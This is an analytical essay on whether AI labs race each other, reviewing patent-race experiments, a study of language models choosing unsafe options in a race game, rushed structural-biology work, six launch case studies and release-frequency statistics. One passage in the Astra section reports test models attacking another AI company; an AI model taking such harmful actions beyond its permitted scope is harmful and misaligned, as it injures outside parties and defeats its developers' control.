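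The players also risked only their own winnings, while most of the danger from a carelessly tested AI model falls on outsiders. The experiment doesn't show whether putting others at risk would make people more careful, or less careful because the losses wouldn't be their own.

The finding about copying an opponent's risks seems more useful for AI, but it also depends on what players could see. Players learned after each round whether their opponent had been safe. Labs know when a rival releases a model, but much less about how carefully it was tested. If labs copy each other's carelessness, they are most likely to copy what they can see, such as a missing safety report or a weakened rule.

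### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues gave the same game to seven language models. The team included both of the original experimenters. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models.

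The models didn't respond consistently to their position in the race. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. But when its instructions described the company's executive as a risk-taker, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal has the same cause as the problem in the human data, since a model that often chooses Unsafe will often be in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano's choices hardly depended on its position.

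Changing the executive's attitude in the instructions from very cautious to very bold had a far larger effect, raising the share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail for one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among them. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22% of questions about how a move would change the state of the race.

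People run the labs, so none of this is evidence about how labs behave. It would become relevant if a company let AI agents decide how much testing to do. The choice of model and the wording of its instructions could then matter more than whether the company was ahead.

### Effort when level, ahead or behind

The evidence is better on how hard people work in a race. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (2025), 94 people played 470 two-player races. The game was a version of Fudenberg and colleagues' race with delayed information. Each round, a player could invest nothing, 1 point of effort at a cost of 0.2, or 2 points at a cost of 0.8. The first to collect 16 points won a prize of 20. If both players invested, each also gained a point from the other's work. Some races started at or near zero, others about halfway to the target.

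| Position | Average effort, long races | Average effort, short races |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Leader | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Follower | 0.84 | 0.96 |

Followers put in little more than half as much effort as players who were level. The experimenters had predicted this order from theory, unlike the effect of position on risk-taking. The order held in both long and short races, and almost all the differences were highly significant.

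Followers did not quit as completely as the theory predicts, though. A player who started at least two points behind should have invested nothing from the first round on, but these pairs still wasted money competing. Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time, so most of the followers' extra effort achieved nothing. People may dislike giving up, or hope that the leader will make a mistake. Either could also be true of a company's founders and investors.

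Players also invested more after a round in which they had gained from each other's work. This might mean followers keep trying when they can learn from the leader, which would fit an industry where labs copy each other so much. But a player could gain from the other's work only if both had just invested, and people who invest in one round often invest in the next anyway, so the result may partly reflect habit.

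An earlier experiment, Zizzo (2002), tested Harris and Vickers's race with uncertain progress on 36 people. According to the summary in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, leaders did not invest more than followers, and investment did not change with the gap as the theory predicted. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Luck also affected how far an investment took a player, whereas in the 2025 experiment effort always produced the same progress, so followers could see exactly how bad their position was. AI research is closer to Zizzo's game in this respect, because nobody knows in advance how good the next model will be. Labs that are behind may therefore be less discouraged than the players in the table.

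The same summary describes two other experiments. Aghion and co-authors (2018) found that tougher competition raised investment by players who were level and lowered it for those behind, as their inverted-U theory predicts. Silipo (2005) let players choose to cooperate or compete. They were more likely to cooperate if they started level, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. This is discouraging for agreements between labs whose leaders think a decisive advance is near.

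All of these players made decisions about small sums in a session of an hour or two. The 94 people in the 2025 experiment earned about 29 Canadian dollars each. They had no investors, staff or reputation to protect. They could also change their effort instantly, which labs can't do, so a lab that falls behind would probably slow down more gradually than they did.

### Do visible leads discourage entrants?

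Programming contests come a little closer to real research. The online platform Kaggle runs contests in which teams compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. A public leaderboard shows every team's scores as they arrive, much as benchmark rankings show how AI models compare. *Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall, 2020) studied 57 of these contests, with prizes from $1,000 to $500,000 and an average of 894 teams.

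Teams were more likely to stop when they were further behind. If a team's score was one standard deviation further from the top score, its latest submission was 2.8 percentage points more likely to be its last. That is a large increase, since only about 6% of all submissions were a team's last.

But the effect was concentrated among weak teams. For teams that scored in the top quarter of a contest, being further behind made almost no difference to whether they stopped. Lemus and Marshall also looked at what happened just after a submission raised the top score by a clear margin, the closest equivalent in these contests to a leading lab's release. Submissions fell by about 2% overall, but teams that went on to finish in the top ten sent in about 5% more.

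This matches the idea that the same launch can push strong rivals to work harder and discourage weak ones. The top ten teams are an imperfect comparison for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because Lemus and Marshall identified the strong teams by their results, and teams that keep trying get better results. Some of the teams counted as weak may have been capable ones that gave up, which would make strong teams look harder to discourage than they are.

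Visible leaderboards discouraged some contest entrants but didn't reduce the total amount of work. Lemus and Marshall modeled the contests and estimated that hiding the scores would reduce submissions by 21% on average, mostly because strong teams would send fewer, and lower the best score by 1.7%. A team that can't see its rivals' scores may stop because it wrongly thinks it has done enough.

They then tested this by running 44 contests for students and showing the leaderboard in a randomly chosen half. The contests with a visible leaderboard received more submissions and produced better top scores. The random assignment makes this the strongest evidence here that information about rivals increases effort overall.

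An AI release that shows how good the leader is might have the same effect, but the costs differ. Lemus and Marshall estimate that an average submission cost a team about $171 in time and effort, so a team that was behind could try again cheaply. An AI lab may need a new training run that costs many millions of dollars. An AI release also often gives rivals something to copy, while Kaggle's leaderboard shows scores but not methods.

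### Faster and worse work in structural biology

The effect of racing on the quality of work is closer to the question about safety, but none of these contests shows it. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measures this effect in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Scientists want to be the first to publish a shape, and they also have to deposit it in a public database. The database records how well the shape fits the experimental data, using objective measures that a more persuasive paper can't improve.

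Some proteins matter much more than others, for example because they could help researchers develop a drug. Hill and Stein used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how often other papers would cite its structure. They called this prediction the project's potential, and compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th.

High-potential projects were about 4 percentage points more likely to involve a race between teams, up from around 6%. Scientists finished these projects two and a half months (11%) sooner, and the projects' quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

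This could have an innocent explanation. Important proteins might be harder to work on, and then the work would be worse even without any competition. Hill and Stein tried to rule this out in several ways:

- They controlled for the size of each protein, since large ones are harder. This reduced the effect on quality by only about 10%.
- They compared projects led by the same scientist, in case careless scientists choose important projects. The effect on quality fell to about 0.5 standard deviations but remained clear. The effect on speed was no longer statistically significant.
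- They looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to map as many proteins as possible. These groups published only 19% of their structures in journals, against 83% for other scientists, so they had much less reason to race.

The third comparison is the most important because it suggests that difficulty alone doesn't explain the lower quality of work on important proteins. The publicly funded groups worked on important proteins too, but they spent longer on them, and the quality of their work fell much less. Hill and Stein attribute the difference between the two kinds of scientist to competition. They estimate that competition made scientists finish high-potential projects over four months (about 20%) sooner and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations. They consider the quality figure conservative, because the publicly funded groups may have cared a little about being first too.

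They also ran a survey experiment with scientists from several fields, randomly varying how much competition a described project faced. Scientists said they would work faster and make fewer quality checks when competition was greater. Survey answers may differ from actual behavior, but here they agree with the database evidence.

People rushed even though coming second was still rewarded. Hill and Stein (2023) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that a team beaten to a discovery was only 2.6% less likely to publish its work, although the work received less attention. So a decent reward for second place, which AI labs also have, may not be enough to prevent rushing.

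One main difference from AI is that these scientists mostly couldn't see how far their rivals had got. They hurried because somebody might publish first, so they were more like a lab that expects a rival's release than one that has just seen it. The study therefore supports the idea that competition reduces care, but it doesn't show that a frontier release does.

The other is that mistakes in this field are fairly easy to fix. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again, at an estimated total cost of between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. An AI lab, by contrast, can't undo the harm if its release has already helped someone carry out a serious attack. Scientists also rushed even though the database makes poor work visible to everyone. The temptation to rush could be stronger in AI safety testing, which outsiders can hardly see.

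### How common are patent races?

If followers usually gave up as soon as they fell behind, there would be few races to observe. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, found a way to count races using rejected patent claims. The US patent office normally keeps an application secret for at least 18 months, so a second company can apply for a patent on the same invention without knowing that it has already lost. The examiner later rejects the second company's overlapping claims, which leaves a record of the race.

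By this measure, 10% to 11% of patents were part of a race, and races were especially common in information technology. Companies therefore often continue almost to the end against a rival who turns out to be ahead. But these companies didn't know they were behind, so their persistence is weak evidence of how they would have reacted to a visible lead. The method also misses every race in which one company dropped out early, which is where discouragement would show up.

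Thompson and Kuhn also found that winners were 11% more likely than losers to do related research afterwards, and did 14% more of it. However, winning or losing one race had no detectable effect on a company's total research spending or profits. The largest companies win and lose so many races that a single result hardly matters. The same may be true of Google and Meta, but probably not of a company that depends on its best AI model.

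### Position may affect effort and risk in opposite ways

Players who fall behind in these experiments tend to work less, but they may also take more risks. A player can easily do both. Effort is spent whether or not the player wins, so it becomes less worthwhile as winning becomes less likely, and a risk that could ruin a winner matters less to someone who expects to lose anyway. Fernández Domingos and Han also cite earlier experiments with other kinds of contest, in which people often took greater risks when they had little chance of winning.

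The evidence for a fall in effort is stronger than the evidence for a rise in risk-taking. Experimenters predicted the fall in effort and then found it, and weak teams on Kaggle behaved similarly, although Zizzo's experiment is an exception. The evidence for a rise in risk-taking comes from an exploratory analysis of a game that protected losers from setbacks. That finding also conflicts with Armstrong and colleagues' theory, in which the threat of a follower catching up makes the leader less careful.

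If both patterns hold for AI labs, a lab that falls far behind could cut its research budget and shorten its safety tests at the same time. Lower spending would then not mean that the pressure on safety had eased. Labs that are nearly level would put in the most effort, and results from structural biology suggest they would also rush. No experiment described here let the same people choose both how hard to work and how careful to be, though labs must choose both.

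## Six launches and what rivals did next

A real AI launch can't be repeated under different conditions, as an experimental race can, so the evidence has to come from what rivals had planned before the launch and what they changed afterward.

People who argue that AI labs race each other tend to cite the same few launches. Six of them, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to a cluster of announcements in September 2026, left enough public evidence to examine. The sample is biased toward launches that drew a reaction, because a launch that rivals ignore rarely becomes famous. Strong reactions to all six would therefore be little evidence about ordinary launches, but weak reactions to several would be evidence against the idea that every strong release speeds up all rivals.

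In each case, it matters whether a lab only moved a launch date or also changed its research, for example by merging teams or buying more chips.

### ChatGPT, November 2022

ChatGPT set off the best-known reaction, but OpenAI launched it in response to a product that no rival had released yet. Picciano (2023) reprints a New York Times column in which Kevin Roose reported that OpenAI's staff got an unexpected order in mid-November to release a chatbot quickly. Until then, the company had planned to wait for GPT-4, which was nearly ready. Willison's *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* summarizes the main motive in Roose's account as fear that other companies would upstage OpenAI. The Atlantic reported a year later that OpenAI's leaders had Anthropic in mind, which had built a chatbot but did not open it to customers until March 2023.

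If OpenAI would otherwise have waited for GPT-4, which came out on 14 March 2023, this fear brought its chatbot forward by 104 days. This figure is rough because GPT-4 might have come out on a different date without ChatGPT. OpenAI said it launched the chatbot to collect feedback from users. That explains why a company would release a chatbot built on an older model, but not why staff had only about two weeks to do it.

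The hurry had little to do with a big prize. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expected the chatbot to attract almost no attention.

Google was clearly in no rush to launch a public chatbot. It had announced its conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021 but had let only small groups try it. In December 2022, after ChatGPT had become a sensation, Google's leaders still told employees that the company had to be more careful than a start-up because it had more of a reputation to lose.

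Google changed course within weeks of ChatGPT's release. In December 2022, Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times, from a memo and an audio recording, that chief executive Sundar Pichai had upended the work of numerous groups to respond to ChatGPT. Google reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to develop and release AI products before a conference in May. In a later article carried by Deccan Herald, the Times reported from a slide presentation that Google planned to unveil more than 20 products in 2023 and demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features. At the conference on 10 May 2023, Google presented more than 25 products and features that used its new PaLM 2 model, along with an experimental AI search.

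Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT came out, but at first only selected testers could use it. The public in the US and UK could join a waiting list from 21 March, 111 days after ChatGPT's release. Microsoft probably influenced the timing of the February announcement, as it presented a version of its Bing search engine with an OpenAI chatbot the next day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know "that we made them dance", as quoted in Neuron Makers' *Code Red*.

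Nobody knows when Google would have launched a chatbot without ChatGPT. It had kept LaMDA from the general public for 18 months, so ChatGPT probably brought Bard forward by at least several months. Documents, a recording and a clear break with Google's earlier behavior support this. But without ChatGPT, someone else would soon have shown how many people wanted a chatbot. Anthropic had one, and the Chinese search company Baidu was working on one. ChatGPT may therefore have started the wave of chatbots only a few months early.

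At first Google moved people out of research and into products, and Bard ran on a smaller version of its existing LaMDA model. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, describes dozens of projects to add generative AI to Google products, an effort one employee compared to throwing spaghetti at the wall. Other employees were glad to be building products at last. Moving researchers to product work could even have slowed Google's research for a while.

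The reaction fits the idea of a rival learning that the prize is bigger than it thought. Google already knew such a chatbot was possible because it had built one, but it needed to see that tens of millions of people would use it. Estimates of ChatGPT's audience after two months ranged from about 30 million users, the figure Willison trusts more, to 100 million. Even the lower number was enough to worry a company that makes its money from search.

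### GPT-4, March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. On the same day, Anthropic opened its Claude chatbot to businesses, and Google offered developers access to its PaLM model and announced AI writing tools for Gmail and Docs. At most, GPT-4 influenced the date the two companies chose.

Anthropic and Google could have known that GPT-4 was coming, because a Microsoft executive in Germany had said publicly on 9 March that it would arrive the following week. But Anthropic said it had been testing Claude with partners such as Notion and Quora for several months, and Google's writing tools went only to testers at first. If GPT-4 affected either release date, it probably did so by a few days, and no documents or insider accounts have emerged to show that it did.

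Baidu launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot, two days after GPT-4, but it was keeping to an earlier schedule. Picciano had passed on a Reuters report in early February that Baidu was preparing a chatbot for March. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March, having said in early February that it would do so in the coming weeks. Three rivals launched within a week of GPT-4, but there is no good evidence that any of them was responding to it. An article republished by the AI Now Institute mentions that Bard and GPT-4 came out in the same month, but it names ChatGPT as the release that had probably pushed other companies to deploy.

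Google made a bigger change on 20 April, when it merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind. Pichai wrote that the merger would significantly accelerate the company's progress in AI. The combined group built the Gemini models. Gemini Ultra, the most capable of the first generation, became available to the public in February 2024, almost 11 months after GPT-4.

The merger was a change in research, and Google's chief executive said it was meant to speed things up. Its cause is less clear. GPT-4 had come out only five weeks earlier, which is a short time to plan a merger of that size, so Google may have begun considering it after ChatGPT. The two groups had also been competing for the same computing power and duplicating some work, which was a reason to merge them whatever OpenAI did. GPT-4 probably added urgency to a plan already under way.

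Anthropic was also trying to raise a great deal of money that spring. In documents that TechCrunch obtained, it told investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. A lab that is behind and believes this should either spend heavily right away or give up, and Anthropic spent heavily. But a company looking for investors has good reason to make the race sound urgent, and Anthropic would have needed the money even if GPT-4 had come out six months later.

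### GPT-4o, May 2024

Google had announced well in advance that its 2024 developer conference would begin on 14 May. On 10 May, OpenAI said it would hold a live event on the 13th. At the event, it presented GPT-4o, a model that could handle text, images and sound and hold a spoken conversation with almost no delay.

Google had no time to change its products overnight, so it went ahead with new versions of Gemini and a prototype assistant that could talk about what a phone's camera was pointing at. It had posted a short video of that assistant a few hours before OpenAI's event, so at most it adjusted its publicity.

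Google's conference may have sped up OpenAI's release of GPT-4o. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that OpenAI's executives had wanted to present the model before the conference to draw attention away from Google. In August 2025, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued OpenAI. They allege that the company had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024 and that Altman moved the launch up when he learned of Google's date. If so, the release could have come weeks or months early. But the parents want to show that OpenAI rushed, and OpenAI has not published its original schedule.

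The delay to the voice feature supports the idea that OpenAI picked the date for publicity. OpenAI demonstrated the feature on 13 May and promised it to some paying users within weeks. In late June it postponed the feature by a month, and most subscribers had to wait until September. If OpenAI had waited until everything was ready, it would have held the event later. But technology companies often show features too early, and the text version of GPT-4o worked on the day.

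OpenAI most likely chose the date to preempt Google. How much time it gained is unknown, but it may have been as little as a few days.

There is no sign that GPT-4o changed anyone's research. Anthropic released a strong new model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 38 days after GPT-4o came out, but it had already said in March that it planned frequent updates over the following months.

### DeepSeek R1, January 2025

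The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025 and published the weights. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on many maths and coding tests, and DeepSeek charged far less for it. The strongest reaction came on 27 January, when DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store and the chip company Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value.

That evening Altman praised R1 on X and wrote, "we will pull up some releases". Heads of frontier labs rarely say outright that they will release models sooner because of a rival. But the post alone does not settle whether a frontier release speeds up rival labs and cuts their safety effort.

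The timing of OpenAI's next model doesn't support this. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, 11 days after R1. But Altman had written on 17 January, before R1 came out, that OpenAI planned to ship o3-mini in a couple of weeks, so it arrived on schedule. OpenAI had also said in December that the full o3 model would follow shortly after o3-mini, but it didn't come out until 16 April. In between, Altman cancelled its separate release and then changed his mind.

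OpenAI launched a research tool called Deep Research on 2 February and the GPT-4.5 model on 27 February. Either could have come out earlier than planned, since OpenAI had not publicly announced a firm date for either. Altman may well have meant what he wrote, but nobody outside the company can tell how many days any release moved.

The changes OpenAI made to how people could use its models are easier to see. R1 was free to use and showed its reasoning in full. On 23 January, Altman said that ChatGPT's free users would get o3-mini, their first access to one of OpenAI's reasoning models. In early February, OpenAI started showing users more of o3-mini's reasoning, a change Altman credited to R1.

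The Information reported that Meta set up several "war rooms" of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had trained and run its models so cheaply. On 24 January, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would spend $60 billion to $65 billion on capital projects in 2025, compared with just under $40 billion in 2024. R1 had come out only four days earlier, which is too little time to plan a budget like that. Meta also didn't release its next models early. Zuckerberg had told investors in October 2024 to expect the first Llama 4 models early in 2025, and Meta released them on 5 April.

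Chinese companies reacted faster. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max on 29 January, the first day of the Lunar New Year, when most of China was on holiday. The date suggests that Alibaba was in a hurry. But it must have trained the model before R1 came out, and it compared the model with DeepSeek-V3, released in December, so it may have been reacting to DeepSeek's earlier success.

Baidu provided the clearest evidence of a changed date in any of the six episodes. In February it announced that its chatbot, Ernie Bot, would become free on 1 April, but it made it free on 16 March, when it released two new models. Baidu also promised to publish the weights of its main model, although its chief executive, Robin Li, had long argued for keeping models closed. He told investors that DeepSeek had shown how much openness could help a model spread.

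However, the 16 days measure the timing of a pricing decision, not the speed of Baidu's research. Tencent, another large Chinese technology company, put R1 straight into its own apps. Because DeepSeek had published the weights, a rival could offer its customers a better model without catching up first.

R1 brought a trailing lab close to the leaders, and companies in the US and China responded with cheaper and more open products, which is consistent with close competition. There is much weaker evidence that any lab reached a new capability sooner in those first weeks, though R1's published methods may have helped other labs later in the year.

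### Gemini 3, November 2025

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. Altman declared OpenAI's code red 13 days later, and GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini. Goldman (2025) pointed out that the companies' positions had reversed since Google declared a code red over ChatGPT three years earlier.

Unnamed sources told The Verge that OpenAI had moved the launch up from later in December. They gave the new date as 9 December, according to Sun (2025). If those sources were right, OpenAI brought the launch forward by at most 20 days, because the original date was still in December and the model came out on the 11th.

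According to The Verge's article, as copied on techyes, OpenAI's planned dates often shift because of development problems, a shortage of servers or rivals' announcements. In this case, though, the sources named competition as the reason. The launch came two days after the new target.

Simo, OpenAI's applications chief, said the company had been building GPT-5.2 "for many months", Kahn reported. On OpenAI's own test of professional tasks, the new model matched or beat human experts 70.9% of the time, compared with 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. The test is not neutral, but the results suggest that OpenAI already had a competitive model when Gemini 3 made the company look behind. OpenAI could correct that impression quickly by launching a few weeks earlier, though some employees reportedly wanted that time to improve the model.

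The Standard's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 after code red push* describes the code red as a way to speed up development, but much of the work went into making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and easier to customise. These product improvements don't necessarily bring the next generation of models closer.

The code red was also meant to be brief. Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reports that Altman later said he expected to end it in January, and that Gemini 3 had hurt OpenAI less than he had feared. OpenAI had reacted to an expected loss of users, most of which didn't happen.

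Qi uses the code red to show what happens when firms try to release first, but it is a poor example because Google had already released its model. Close competition explains the episode better, since Google had caught up with OpenAI or passed it.

### Fable 5.1 and Astra, September 2026

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public. Vetted partners got Mythos 5.1, the same model with safeguards suited to cybersecurity and life sciences work, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). The same day, OpenAI told reporters that its next model, Astra, would come out soon and that only a small group of testers would get its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra two days later.

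OpenAI had meant to release Astra earlier, though by dates alone this would be one of the fastest responses of the six. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 7 August 2026) reports that the company said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's highest category of hacking ability, and that it expanded its safety tests. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who later put the delay at "a certain number of weeks". OpenAI delayed the release because models it was testing in July had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, after which it paused some of its work and added safeguards.

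Altman said that Astra's training had been finished for some time, according to *Anthropic发新模型，OpenAI同日预告新品将安全优先* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经). A research executive told reporters that Astra had been OpenAI's largest training run "by far" and had used more than 100,000 chips at one site in Texas (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). A company has to arrange a training run that size many months ahead, so what Anthropic did on 1 September can't have sped up the making of Astra.

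Fable 5.1 could still have affected the last few days before Astra's launch. On 1 September, OpenAI declined to give a release date, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and then released the model 48 hours later. Announcing that a stronger model was coming soon was also a good way to keep customers from switching to Anthropic. But OpenAI had been talking about Astra for almost a month, and it needed to explain the new restrictions before launch. It also submitted the model to the US government for review before releasing it. No report from OpenAI insiders indicates that Fable 5.1 changed the release date. About the only thing OpenAI clearly updated in response was its launch material, which compared Astra with the two-day-old Fable 5.1.

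The 3 September launch began a staged release. A limited set of organisations got Astra that day, and OpenAI promised it to paying ChatGPT users in the coming days. OpenAI staged the release partly for safety and partly because it needed time to add computing capacity for a very large model.

Anthropic may have been the one that hurried. It had known since early August that Astra was coming, and it launched two days before OpenAI did. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had already suggested that the labs' approaches to safety might put them on different release schedules, because Anthropic had said it didn't need to pause if it followed its safeguards. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave each a reason to look strong that autumn. This evidence is as consistent with Anthropic keeping to its plan while OpenAI fell behind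 as it is with Anthropic hurrying to launch first.

In its research, however, OpenAI had held back larger training runs for Astra's successors and, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, shifted resources towards safety. It restarted one of the large runs on 28 August, four days before Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, so the launch can't have prompted the restart unless OpenAI knew it was coming. Altman told Axios (2026) that he expected progress on safety to set OpenAI's pace from then on. But OpenAI's releases didn't slow down. Sriram (2026), in *OpenAI is launching Astra AI model soon*, expected Astra to be the company's last model for a while, but OpenAI released another one 19 days later.

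The two labs also competed on price. Anthropic kept its main prices for Fable 5.1 but cut the charge for reusing text the model had already processed by 75% (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*). Anthropic estimated that typical work would cost 25% less than before. But Yicai reported that in Artificial Analysis' own tests at the highest setting, a task cost 20% more because the model wrote 1.7 times as much. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 67 days after Astra's launch, at a price 20% below Astra's (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*).

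Google launched Gemini 3.8 Flash in the first week of September and was reportedly working on a stronger coding model to close the gap with the other two labs. A lab discouraged by falling behind would have done less. Altman said in an interview that falling behind at any one stage isn't a disaster, because a lab can catch up with a better model. If he believes that, he has little reason to rush out a model after each rival launch.

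### Rating the evidence

In the table, "strong" means documents or several independent insiders show a changed plan. "Moderate" means there is a credible report or a public statement, but no schedule to check it against. "Weak" means there is little evidence beyond the closeness of the dates. The ratings cover only whether something happened sooner, and a lab can change a price or release a product sooner without changing its research.

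In two of the six episodes, the lab that made the famous launch probably hurried itself. OpenAI released ChatGPT because it feared a rival's chatbot, and it seems to have timed GPT-4o to come before Google's conference. A study of only what rivals did after each launch would miss both cases.

| Launch | What may have moved | Evidence for acceleration | Theory that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | OpenAI's own chatbot, by about three months; Google's chatbot and other AI products, probably by several months | Moderate for OpenAI, strong for Google | Preemption for OpenAI, response to a new prize for Google |
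| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | Anthropic's and Google's same-day launches, by a few days at most; Google's merger of its research groups, by an unknown amount | Weak for the launches, moderate for the merger | None for the launches; the merger fits a delayed response to the prize that ChatGPT revealed |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | OpenAI's own launch, by anything from days to months | Moderate | Preemption |
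| DeepSeek R1, 20 January 2025 | Free access to Baidu's chatbot, by 16 days; some OpenAI releases, by an unknown amount | Strong for Baidu's free access, moderate for OpenAI's intentions, weak for new capabilities | Close competition |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2, by up to 20 days; staff moved to ChatGPT for a month or two | Moderate for the date, strong for the move of staff, weak for research | Close competition |
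| Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 | Astra's launch, by a few days at most, after a delay of several weeks for safety reasons | Weak | None |

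## Release gaps, catching up and dropping out across the industry

The release dates of all the leading labs are a fairer sample than six famous launches. They show how often models appear, how far apart the labs are and which developers gave up, but they don't explain anyone's motives.

### How often labs release models

Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, counted 67 flagship models from seven developers between March 2023 and mid-July 2026.

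| Year | Releases | Average gap, all seven labs | Average gap, Anthropic | Average gap, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8 | 38 days | – | – |
| 2024 | 12 | 29 days | 116 days | 103 days |
| 2025 | 24 | 14 days | 55 days | 52 days |
| 2026, to 16 July | 23 | 8 days | 29 days | 35 days |

Much of the fall in the industry-wide gap between releases comes from new labs entering. If seven labs each release a model every month or two, a new model appears almost every week. But Anthropic and OpenAI also roughly halved the gaps between their own releases in 2025, and Anthropic nearly halved its gap again in 2026.

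Some of this speed-up probably comes from labs releasing smaller improvements as they go instead of saving them for one big flagship. The investor Tunguz (2026) estimates that the average top model keeps first place for 41 days. Yet jumps of three points or more on Artificial Analysis' index came only about every three and a half months, and Tunguz found no upward trend in the major labs' number of monthly releases after November 2025. More frequent releases therefore don't necessarily mean faster research.

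The figures also depend on which models count as flagships. Epoch AI's table of release dates includes seven top models that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta released between 5 February and 23 April 2026, and the median gap between those releases is 11 days. Adding one mid-size model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, cuts the median to 8 days.

SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) used a stricter definition of a release that leaves out minor updates. By June 2026, Anthropic had roughly tripled its yearly rate to six releases, and OpenAI had more than doubled its own to five. Google, Meta and DeepSeek did not speed up steadily, although Google released several models that spring. Both this count and Segreto's omit Meta's Muse Spark, released on 8 April 2026, which scored about as well on Epoch AI's index as Anthropic's best model from February.

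If the two leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI, sped up while the labs behind them didn't, that would fit the prediction that firms work hardest when they are level with each other. But both leaders also had more money coming in and better models to help with their research, and SwiftAlerts acknowledges that release dates can't separate these explanations.

### What chance alone would produce

Suppose that labs ignored each other completely and releases came at random, at a steady average rate. If the median gap is *m* days, the chance that another release follows within *t* days is:

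Chance = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*)

If releases came at random, with no lab reacting to another and a median gap of 11 days, 36% would still be followed by another release within a week. Those launches would seem to have provoked a quick response.

Runs of several launches are also less remarkable than they look. If releases came at random with a median gap of 17 days, which is slower than Segreto's count for 2025, labs would release about 15 models a year. In the 25 days after any given release, they would release another 1.02 models on average, with about an 8% chance of three or more. One run of four releases within 25 days would therefore be normal in a year. At Segreto's average gap of 14 days, the chance of three or more further releases rises to 27%.

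The same applies to July 2026, when Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported the releases of Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6, Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3. With an average gap of eight days, about 8% of releases would start a run of four within eight days, or three or four runs a year. OpenAI had also delayed GPT-5.6's public release at the US government's request, so at least one of the dates had another cause.

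Pure chance is only a rough baseline, because a lab rarely releases a flagship a few days after its last one. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* explains this with a model in which each release has a fixed cost for evaluation, safety work and server setup, so a lab waits until its unreleased improvements are worth that cost. The lab would release at fairly regular intervals even if it ignored its rivals' launches.

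Holidays, by contrast, push launches together. In February 2026, Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai all released models around the Lunar New Year. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) interprets this as implicit coordination, in which each lab expects its competitors to launch then too. That may be right, but a holiday when millions of people have time to try a new app would attract launches anyway.

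### What a proper test would compare

A better test would look at each lab in each week and ask whether it was more likely to release a model just after a rival's launch than at other times. It would have to allow for how long the lab had gone since its own last release:

Chance of a release this week = (usual chance, given the time since the lab's last release) × (effect of a recent rival launch) × (effects of the season and year)

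A launch effect above 1 would suggest that labs release sooner in response to rivals' launches, and an effect below 1 would suggest that they release later. The test should also cover the weeks before a launch, since a lab may try to release first. It should separate launches that widen the leader's advantage from launches that let a follower catch up, because the patent-race models predict different responses to the two, which could cancel out in an average.

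Comparison is difficult because there are hardly any periods without a release. If releases come at random every eight days on average, only about 2% of 30-day periods contain none.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* had this problem when testing whether a model loses market share after a comparable rival appears. It compared 9,306 cases in which a model faced a new rival with only 310 four-week periods without one. Models lost about 23% of their share after a rival's release and about 21% in the periods without one, so the comparison could not show how much of the loss rivals had caused. The paper instead determined which models gained the lost share.

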